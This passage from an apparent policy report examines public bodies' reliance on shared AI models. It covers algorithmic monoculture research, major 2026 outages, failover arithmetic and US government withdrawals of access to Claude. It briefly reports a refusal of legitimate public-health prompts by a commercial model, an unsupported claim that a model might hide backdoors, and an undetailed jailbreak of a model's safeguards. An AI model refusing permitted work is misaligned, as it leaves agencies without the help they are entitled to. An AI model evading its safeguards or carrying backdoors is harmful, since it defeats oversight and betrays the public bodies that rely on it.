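Different prompts for the same model may produce less variety than expected. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found 85,334 different words in reviews written by people, compared with at most 21,059 in GPT-3.5's reviews and between 18,900 and 33,908 in Llama 2's, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Kim and colleagues note that changing the prompt did not solve the problem either. The Montréal pilot of Prompt Commons, however, found that prompt wording clearly changed a model's advice on street planning. These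 findings are compatible because a new prompt can change which answer a model prefers while its answers still cover a narrower range than people's would. Separate prompts can therefore keep one council's wording mistake from spreading to others, but they do little about a mistake in what the model has learned.

There is even less evidence about knowledge bases. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard models answered from their training, and Ron and colleagues' agents worked from one short specification, so neither experiment shows what happens when different models search the same large collection of documents. In principle, if the documents contain a wrong deadline, any model that follows an instruction to answer only from them will repeat it, and a model that follows instructions more closely will repeat it more reliably. A weaker model that ignored the documents might give the right date by luck.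 For such errors, ρ could be close to 1 however many models a government buys.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Sharing a component can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing has gone wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

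If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. Its own recruiter would produce a separate list, and the first name on that list is often better than the second name on the algorithm's. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes this is true on average whenever two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate. It also assumes that the second firm does better when the first firm chooses less accurately, because a strong candidate is then more likely to still be available.

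When both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that each firm will prefer to them, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires would be better overall if both firms kept their recruiters. Each firm considers what it gains from a better first choice and ignores what its competitor loses. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

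The result does not always hold. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better using its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it improves the overall outcome. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. In one with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

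Hospitals that compete for the same nurses fit this model well, and so do schools that compete for head teachers. Most public services do not fit it, because they do not compete in this way. When a benefits office approves a claim, it does not leave another office with a worse choice of claimants. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, applies the model's result to courts and warns that a more accurate algorithm could lower the quality of justice if every court used it. Courts may well lose something if they all read the law in the same way, but the theorem does not support Corbo's conclusion because courts do not compete for defendants.

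### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) review the main objections to it, mostly using hiring as the example, and conclude that several fail.

Creel and Hellman worry that someone a shared algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. One of the three will end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing one can change who that is. If they share one, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had turned down.

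Hedden and Raghavan argue that, without any information about the algorithms, a given social group is equally likely to be shut out whether 90 firms share one algorithm or each use their own. A critic could object that sharing raises this risk, since one badly biased algorithm is more likely than 90 algorithms with the same bias. They answer that people can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. If the 90 firms each have a different favourite, someone who comes second on all 90 lists gets nothing. They add that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

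Another version of the objection is that one fixed ranking gives each candidate either a job or no chance at all, while several rankings might give more people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that candidates do not all have an equal claim to a job. Even if fairness requires giving two people chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first is closer to that than tossing a coin. They also doubt that the same people would be left jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work.

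In their view, some arguments about agency favour a single algorithm and others favour many. With one algorithm, an applicant may have less opportunity to learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. But a system that rewards people for sending out many applications favours those with time and money. A single algorithm can also be easy for people to target and trick, although with many algorithms an applicant can pick one firm and learn to trick its algorithm.

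Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, so separate algorithms can choose better candidates, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's model suggests. This advantage shrinks when the algorithms make similar errors. A shared system can gain the same advantage by combining many judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of many estimates made the best hires, firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst.

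The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. A system that always picks whatever has worked best so far can drop a good option after a few unlucky results and never discover the mistake. If several groups learn separately, it is less likely that all of them will drop it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model with two options and a long enough period, one shared system is more likely than several separate ones to misjudge which option is better. They note that real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying options that look second-best.

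Much of this defence assumes a fixed number of places, each of which only one person can fill. Social housing and school places work this way. If an algorithm wrongly ranks one family too low for a home, another family gets it. Benefits are not rationed like this, so a wrongful refusal does not help anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. They dismiss this scenario for hiring because it would require more jobs, but most entitlements work this way. So the worry about exclusion still applies if several services use one plugin to read identity documents.

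They leave medicine and criminal justice to future research and do not assess a sudden fault that affects everyone at once, so their argument does not change the calculation for the 100 public bodies.

The objection about learning applies to most shared prompts. If 200 councils use the same template for letters about rent arrears, nobody finds out whether a different letter would persuade more tenants to ask for help. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could choose the right algorithm for a whole job market, but a central government team has more control over councils than anyone has over a job market. It could give 20 councils a different template and compare the replies. It could also combine several models in one shared service for more accurate answers, though all 200 councils would still lose that service if its host went down.

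## What stops when a shared service goes down

Outages are easier to study than shared mistakes because everyone notices them at once and the supplier usually publishes a cause. One of the largest began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November 2026, when most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists the Copilot assistant, Teams, several security tools and the file stores SharePoint and OneDrive among the affected services. The fault was in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, not in a language model, and Copilot failed because it depended on the same service.

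### How the Microsoft outage spread

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the failure to an update Microsoft made to the gateways in July. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made parts of a Windows process compete for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines, so the update passed. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

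On 12 November, three fairly ordinary conditions coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, Teams had moved its traffic onto the gateways that carry email, and North American offices were at their busiest. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem from the day before, and later to planned maintenance. The loss meant that each remaining server had to handle about 16% more traffic. When a server stopped responding, the system automatically moved its traffic to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the few still working would have needed to carry over five times their normal share.

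Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. According to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), a senior manager described the response as a "fog of war". Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats on Teams, one of the failing products, and had to search for diagnostic data across separate tracking systems.

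Microsoft puts the length of the November 2026 Exchange Online outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes a customer whose email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing the backlog of email. That was almost 36 hours after the outage began.

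### What public bodies lost

FedScoop names the US House of Representatives, Japan, and Australia's federal police and spy agency among those affected. O'Sullivan (2026) counted at least 17 affected public bodies in Scotland alone in *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*. CBS News' *Detroit, Michigan government offices among those affected by Microsoft outage* (2026) reports that problems at agencies and schools in Southeast Michigan continued into Friday morning.

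Three other accounts describe the stopped work in more detail. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) covers British hospitals, police and courts. *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* (Lotz, 2026) focuses on the United States. *Wlk. Brytania* (Nasz Dziennik, 2026), a Polish news report, collects statements from British police forces and councils.

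| Public body | What stopped | What people did instead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all NHS trusts | Email, and some appointments and operations, including caesareans | Some medical staff used paper records | Breese |
| Metropolitan Police, London | Some online crime reports | British forces asked people to phone | FedScoop, Breese |
| State courts in Maine | Emailed requests for protection orders, which may not have arrived | The courts published a warning | Lotz |
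| State of Michigan | Prompt replies to email | The state told residents to expect delays | FedScoop |
| East Lothian Council, Scotland | Email | The council asked residents to phone | Nasz Dziennik |

Much of this work was only delayed. Lawyers for the US Justice Department asked a judge for more time, and a Manchester judge sent a jury home. The Maine requests were more serious, because a person who had asked the court for protection might have believed it had received the request. Gissou Nia of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Lotz that after a missed request someone could have left the country or moved money out of an account.

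These reports show how widely the effects of one fault can spread. They cannot show how much harm the outage did, because they come mostly from the first week and list disruptions without counting them. The evidence applies well to live plugins and knowledge bases. It applies less to copied prompts, although a council that kept its only copies in SharePoint might have been unable to open them.

### Three AI services in one morning

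On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users at about the same time. Walker wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages were common but that all three going down at once was unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and later recorded another period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem whose effects had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

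The companies did not confirm a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", presumably other companies that use the machines in Memphis. If OpenAI or Anthropic was one of them, that would explain part of the overlap. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were coincidental or came from a dependency that outsiders could not see.

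None of these accounts names a public body that lost work or describes a fallback, meaning a second system or manual procedure for when a shared component is unavailable. But many public bodies were exposed. The US defence department's GenAI.mil portal offers both ChatGPT and Grok, so staff who switched from one to the other that morning could have found neither working, unless the department's versions run on separate machines. GOV.UK Chat may have been unaffected, because it reaches Claude through Amazon and the disruption Anthropic reported was to its own website, programming interface and tools.

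### A fire at a government data centre

On the evening of 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a government-owned data centre that runs computers for much of South Korea's central government. The interior ministry first counted 647 systems out of service, then corrected this to 709 in October after recovering the software that held the full inventory. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and operators shut down the others to protect them.

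Mobile identity cards, postal banking and the online portal for official documents all stopped working. The government sent people to local offices and substitute websites. Two weeks later, most of the 709 systems were still down.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a store for civil servants' working files that held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. The personnel ministry had told its staff to keep all their work there. Public ownership kept foreign companies and governments out of the matter, but it did not ensure that a second copy existed in another city. A library of a few hundred prompts is easy to back up elsewhere because it fits on a memory stick. A large knowledge base is harder to copy, and its search index must also be copied or rebuilt.

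### Why user reports are a weak measure of downtime

Outages like these are rare, and small ones seldom make the news. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, tried to count AI disruptions more systematically. It used about 3.7 million problem reports that Americans submitted to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Together, the four services had six days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

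Ookla counts a day of serious disruption when a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. If two services pass that threshold on the same date, they add two days to the total. Because the median covers the whole period, a fast-growing service can pass the threshold without becoming less reliable. For example, a service with a median of 20 reports a day has a threshold of 200. If its number of users grows twelvefold and they have problems as often as before, an ordinary day brings about 240 reports and counts as a serious disruption.

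Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and many more from July, as its use grew. Some of the 39 days when its reports passed ten times their median were surely real failures, but the count doesn't distinguish failures from growth in use. ChatGPT had only two such days in the same quarter, though it had four of the five largest spikes in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. When people complain about a service every day, only a much bigger problem pushes its reports past ten times their median.

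The count also doesn't reflect how long an outage lasts, so a 20-minute outage and a 20-hour outage can each add one day. People sometimes blame the wrong service. On 3 September Walker noted reports of trouble with Gemini, although Google had not confirmed an outage. A resident whose council chatbot stops working will probably complain to the council, without knowing which model it uses.

A public body would learn more from its own records. If its software logs every request that fails or takes too long, the body knows how many minutes it lost and which staff were affected. It can then compare those minutes with the supplier's figures, which may show a longer or shorter outage than its staff experienced.

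### The arithmetic of a second supplier

Suppliers usually state reliability as availability, the percentage of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of them, or about 44 hours. If a body has two such suppliers and they fail independently, both are down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes

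If a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a cause that also stops the other, such as a common host, both are down together for 4.4 of the 44 hours. Each supplier's remaining downtime, 0.45% of the year, is independent and overlaps with the other's by chance for about 11 minutes. Joint downtime then totals about 4.6 hours, some 20 times as long as under full independence.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two suppliers both down, per year | Three suppliers all down, per year |
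|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |

A third supplier barely helps once outages have a common cause. If 10% of each supplier's downtime is shared, adding a third prevents about 11 minutes of downtime a year. Halving the shared portion to 5% prevents more than two hours, even with only two suppliers. A body with money for one improvement should therefore look for the host, login system or network its two suppliers have in common before contracting a third.

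The table also shows why the events of 3 September made people suspicious. If outages were independent and spread evenly over the year, three services with 99.5% availability would all be down together for about four seconds a year. But services are more likely to fail when they are busy, and this was a weekday morning in America. The companies also reported higher error rates for some users, which are more common than complete outages. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the suppliers share anything, but it is a good reason to ask them whether they do.

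An annual uptime percentage doesn't show whether a service had many short outages or one long one. A service could fail for 24 hours, as Microsoft's did, and still reach 99.5% for the year if its other outages totalled less than 20 hours. Two hundred outages of 13 minutes each would produce about the same percentage. Most offices could tolerate those, but a hospital that loses a whole day has to cancel operations. A buyer therefore needs a contract that limits the length of any one outage as well as the yearly total.

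### Switching to another system

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves to the second supplier immediately. In practice, someone has to notice the failure, decide it is serious and change the settings. If the 44 hours consist of 20 outages and a tenth of those affect both suppliers, staff will have to switch 18 times a year. If each switch takes half an hour, the body loses nine hours a year, about twice what it loses to outages that affect both suppliers.

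Software can switch to a second model in seconds. Usually, a small program sits between the assistant and the models and sends each request to the second model when the first returns errors or takes too long. This program should run on a different host from the first model, or it will fail when that host does. It also needs a rule for partial failures, in which a model still answers but some requests get lost, and it should not switch back and forth each time the first model briefly recovers.

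The November outage is the best available evidence that automatic switching can make a failure worse. Microsoft's system moved traffic away from failing servers, as designed, but all the servers had the same defect. Reuters reports that the company now plans to add load shedding, which means turning away some requests so that the rest get through, and to divide traffic by region so that an overload in one doesn't spread to others. Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Nobody can yet say whether these measures would have stopped the November outage.

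Public bodies that share a fallback need similar limits. Suppose 200 councils use one AI supplier and all name the same second supplier as their reserve. Each council tests the switch on a quiet afternoon, and it works because a single council adds little to the second supplier's load. When the first supplier fails, all 200 switch in the same minute. If the second supplier has spare capacity for only 50, most of the tests were misleading. Even the users it accepts might wait much longer for answers, as users did in the Lisbon chatbot trial when the load rose.

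The councils could pay the second supplier to reserve capacity, which is expensive if they hardly ever use it. They could also agree in advance which services get capacity first, so that an assistant for urgent housing cases keeps working while one that drafts newsletters waits. Only a central body, or the councils acting together, can test these arrangements properly, because the test requires moving many users to the second supplier on the same day.

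### Testing prompts, plugins and documents

A second model is not much use if the prompts do not work on it. Some differences between models are obvious, such as a letter in the wrong tone, while others stop the system. For example, if a plugin accepts only a case number from the assistant, it may reject every reply from a model that adds a polite sentence.

A body can guard against this by testing both models on a fixed set of questions with approved answers whenever someone changes the prompt or a supplier changes a model. Sending perhaps one request in fifty to the second model all year would also reveal problems early. Unlike a written plan, it would confirm that the account works and the access keys have not expired.

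The second model must also be able to reach the same material. An assistant that answers from a knowledge base needs a copy of the documents and index outside the first host. A plugin needs permission to open the case records from the second system, which a security team has to approve before the emergency. If the records system is down, switching models will not help.

A tested reserve can still be out of date, because a central team that corrects a prompt or fixes a plugin has to correct the reserve as well. This can be slow even for a company the size of Microsoft. Jason Henderson, one of its presidents, wrote in a memo reported by Reuters that an urgent fix in a separate recent incident had taken five to six days to reach all its servers. A correction to a single live component may therefore take most of a week to reach every user, although people who favour such a component expect it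 to arrive at once. But faster releases also spread defects faster, and the July update might have done less damage if it had reached only a few regions by November.

### Doing the work by hand

During the Microsoft outage, many public bodies fell back on telephones and paper, and some organisations on fax machines. The Welsh government said it was using back-up systems where necessary. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the US National Center for State Courts, told Lotz that courts typically have plans for working manually. These methods seem to have kept much urgent work going, at a lower level than usual. Hospitals treated patients using paper notes but cancelled operations.

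A manual fallback can also depend on the failed system. Lotz found that some of the American cities that lost email had trouble with their phone systems. A phone number on a council's website is a sound fallback only if the phones do not run through the same supplier. Staff also need a printed list of numbers in case they can't open the directory.

Staffing matters as much as equipment. If an assistant lets ten people do work that used to take fifteen, those ten can do about two thirds of it by hand, if they still know how. After a one-day outage they are a third of a day behind. If they can work 10% above their normal load, they would need more than three days to catch up, and more than three months after a month-long outage. An office can plan for this by deciding which third of the work can wait.

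We can infer little about gradual skill loss from the evidence on email, because staff in November 2026 still knew how to answer a telephone and write on paper. An official who has let an assistant summarise case files for three years may be slower at reading them, or may never have learned to work without it. Tabletop exercises like the Australian one cannot show whether this has happened, because participants only talk through what they would do. A more useful test would be to switch the assistant off without warning for one working day, in several offices at once, and record how many cases staff complete and how many mistakes they make.

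## What happens when a supplier or a government withdraws access

Engineers can repair an outage, but a withdrawal of access lasts until the people who ordered it change their minds or a court overrules them, and spare servers do not shorten it. In 2026, two American government orders cut public bodies off from AI models. In February, the President told every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers.

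### Why the US government ordered agencies off Claude

The fullest record of the February order is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through contractors who built it into their own products. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

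Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to a company setting such limits at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

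Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, added a security argument in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In court, the government stopped relying on the risk of interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence against Anthropic's account that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

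The department therefore had close to what supporters of public control want, a model that its supplier could not switch off. It still lost the model because the order came from its own government.

### What each agency lost

President Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February. It required every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Many civilian agencies acted within hours or days.

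| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its Claude service |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models within a week |
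| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for the whole department |

When GSA suspended Claude on USAi, that one decision removed the model from every agency on the shared platform. USAi also carried models from other companies, so someone who used its chat tool to draft emails could switch to one of them the same afternoon. But an agency that had built its own application on Claude had to retest the application with a different model.

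On 2 March, three days after the President's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A department that already had a list of the systems using Claude could have spent those days replacing it. The loss was greater at the nuclear agency because the pause applied to the work itself. The ruling does not record how much work any agency lost or delayed.

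Contractors had a harder time than people who used Claude only through a chat window. One Anthropic partner moved to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government, and did not know which rules applied to products they had used Claude to help make. The associations opposed the ban and so had reason to stress the disruption, but the difficulty is real. An agency can block a website in an hour, but to find a model inside a subcontractor's software, it has to ask every contractor.

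### How long the Pentagon took to switch

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven, a military data platform run by the contractor Palantir, had switched "months ago". Michael did not explain what the 90% was a percentage of. If he meant 90% of systems, and engineers had left the hardest ones until last, the remaining tenth could require much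 more than a tenth of the work.

The department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, though 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. The switch took a little over seven months from the President's order.

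Testing accounts for some of that time. Before the department uses a new Claude model in operations, it and the cloud providers run security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and with people's answers. A replacement from another company presumably needs at least as much scrutiny, because the testers have less experience with it. Contractors also have to change the software around the model. Neither the ruling nor Michael gives a cost for any of this.

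It is also unclear whether the replacements work as well. Michael, who had led the department's side of the dispute, told Vincent that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official, speaking anonymously, said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that Claude is the better model, because the official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents. To measure how the switch affected quality, the department would have to give the old and new systems the same tasks and publish the scores.

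Michael said that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". However, a second model makes switching faster only if it has already passed its tests on the same network. GenAI.mil offered several models for unclassified work, but this did not give the classified systems an approved substitute.

Most public bodies would find switching easier than the Pentagon did. A council whose staff paste shared prompts into an assistant is in a similar position to a USAi user who picks another model from a menu, and would mainly need to check the answers. Plugins that read case records and knowledge bases built into benefits systems are more like Maven, so switching them could take closer to seven months, although a council has no classified networks to slow it down.

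### Two laws and two courts

The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. In California, Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation on 26 March. In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not take defence contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude in their other business.

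Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the President's post. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and broken the law governing the first designation. She cited, among other evidence, an email in which Michael told Anthropic "we are very close here" on a new contract, one day after the department formally declared the company a risk. She ruled for the government on some points. For example, she rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including the health department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude.

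The ruling did not require the department to resume using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier but that the wider measures were illegal. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the second designation, with one of the three judges dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

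Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in late November that the court probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Anthropic is still shut out of the Pentagon, but civilian agencies are buying from it again. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and quotes the Energy Department's top IT official as saying that "everybody wants" Claude.

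For civilian agencies, the injunction came 27 days after the President's order. An agency that relied on the courts to restore access would have needed a fallback for about a month. Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue at once, but a supplier with a small government business might have accepted the ban.

### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

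An order aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to do this. A public body with foreign staff might then have to prove who was using its assistant, or stop some employees from using it.

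The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company replied that the method was narrow, that it had revealed only minor software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

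FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that access returned after the government and Anthropic agreed on guardrails. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks after imposing them.

The suspension probably did little damage to public services. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few public bodies could have come to depend on it. GOV.UK Chat had opened to all the app's users in May and must have been running on an older Claude model, which the order did not cover. One exception is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. The headline links this loss to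 the Pentagon's designation, so the export order may not have caused it.

Mythos is also the best candidate for something agencies could not easily replace. It is strong at finding software flaws, and other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on uses for it while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Lin treated this work as a reason to doubt the government's fears of sabotage. If an ordinary model had been just as good, officials could easily have avoided the embarrassment by using it instead.

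The June order gave customers no notice, whereas the February order had given the heaviest user six months. If the June order had covered every Claude model, GOV.UK Chat would probably have stopped answering that evening. Its private instance at Amazon would not have protected it, because Amazon is also an American company and has to obey American export law. A second supplier or an open-weight model on British machines would have helped, but only if GDS had already tested its prompts and knowledge base with the replacement.

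### Retired models and refused requests

Access can also end slowly and without a dispute. AI companies stop running old versions of their models as they release new ones, and the version of Claude in the GOV.UK Chat pilot dates from May 2025. According to Lin's ruling, a retirement is more disruptive than a software update because a company cannot patch a Claude model the way it patches a word processor. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Every prompt template that worked on the old model then needs checking on the new one.

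Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice, or about 42 working days, before it retires a public model. If one person can properly retest five templates a day, retesting the 66 items in the London prompt library for one assistant would take 13 working days, well within the notice period. But the library serves four assistants. If all four changed models in the same two months, the work would take 53 working days, longer than the notice period, and would still not cover the versions that boroughs had copied and edited.

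A model can also become unavailable for one kind of work while remaining available for others. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A commercial safeguard may well mistake a public health question about a dangerous disease for a request to misuse one. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to remove the obstacle. A large federal agency can get that kind of help, but a county health office using the same prompts might just find that some no longer work.

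### When a one-dollar price runs out

Agencies can also lose access because of price. GSA's OneGov deals of 2025 offered federal agencies AI tools almost free, but for limited periods. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude. Google's price was 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI's was 42 cents until March 2027. The President's order interrupted the Claude offer halfway through its year. GSA launched USAi for free but has been considering how to charge for it.

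A low price brings in users, and once staff have built prompts and plugins around a product, leaving it costs money. Suppose a hypothetical agency with 5,000 users would have to spend $600,000 to move to an equally good rival. Over one year, the agency buys 60,000 user-months, so the supplier can charge up to $10 per user per month more than its rival before leaving saves any money. Over three years, the switching cost is spread over 180,000 user-months, so the supplier can charge only about $3.33 more.

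The agency can therefore limit what it will overpay by lowering its switching cost before the discount ends. If it keeps its prompts in plain text, tests them on a second model and cuts the cost of moving to $120,000, the one-year margin falls from $10 to $2. Comparing prices over several years also helps, since a move that looks too expensive over one year may pay for itself over two. Agencies that only used the tools for occasional drafting have little to move, so they can accept the discount with little risk of lock-in.

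### Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven tools

British departments depend on the same companies. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, rely on models from American firms. The department withheld its plans for continuing work if it lost access to those models. The information had been requested by a British AI company that stands to gain if departments worry about American suppliers.

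The requester's interest does not make the count wrong, but the count is a rough measure of exposure because a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that ministers rely on in an emergency. Nationality matters less than how a department runs the model. The US government could cut off a live service in an evening, as it did in June, but it could not easily stop an open-weight model that a department had already copied to British servers.

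Outsiders can infer little from the department's refusal to publish its plans, because good and bad plans alike may contain details that would help an attacker, such as which systems have no substitute. But Parliament and the public cannot tell whether the department has ever tested the plans. It could publish the date of its last test and how many of the eleven tools passed, which would reveal little of use to an attacker.

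### What exit terms can and cannot do

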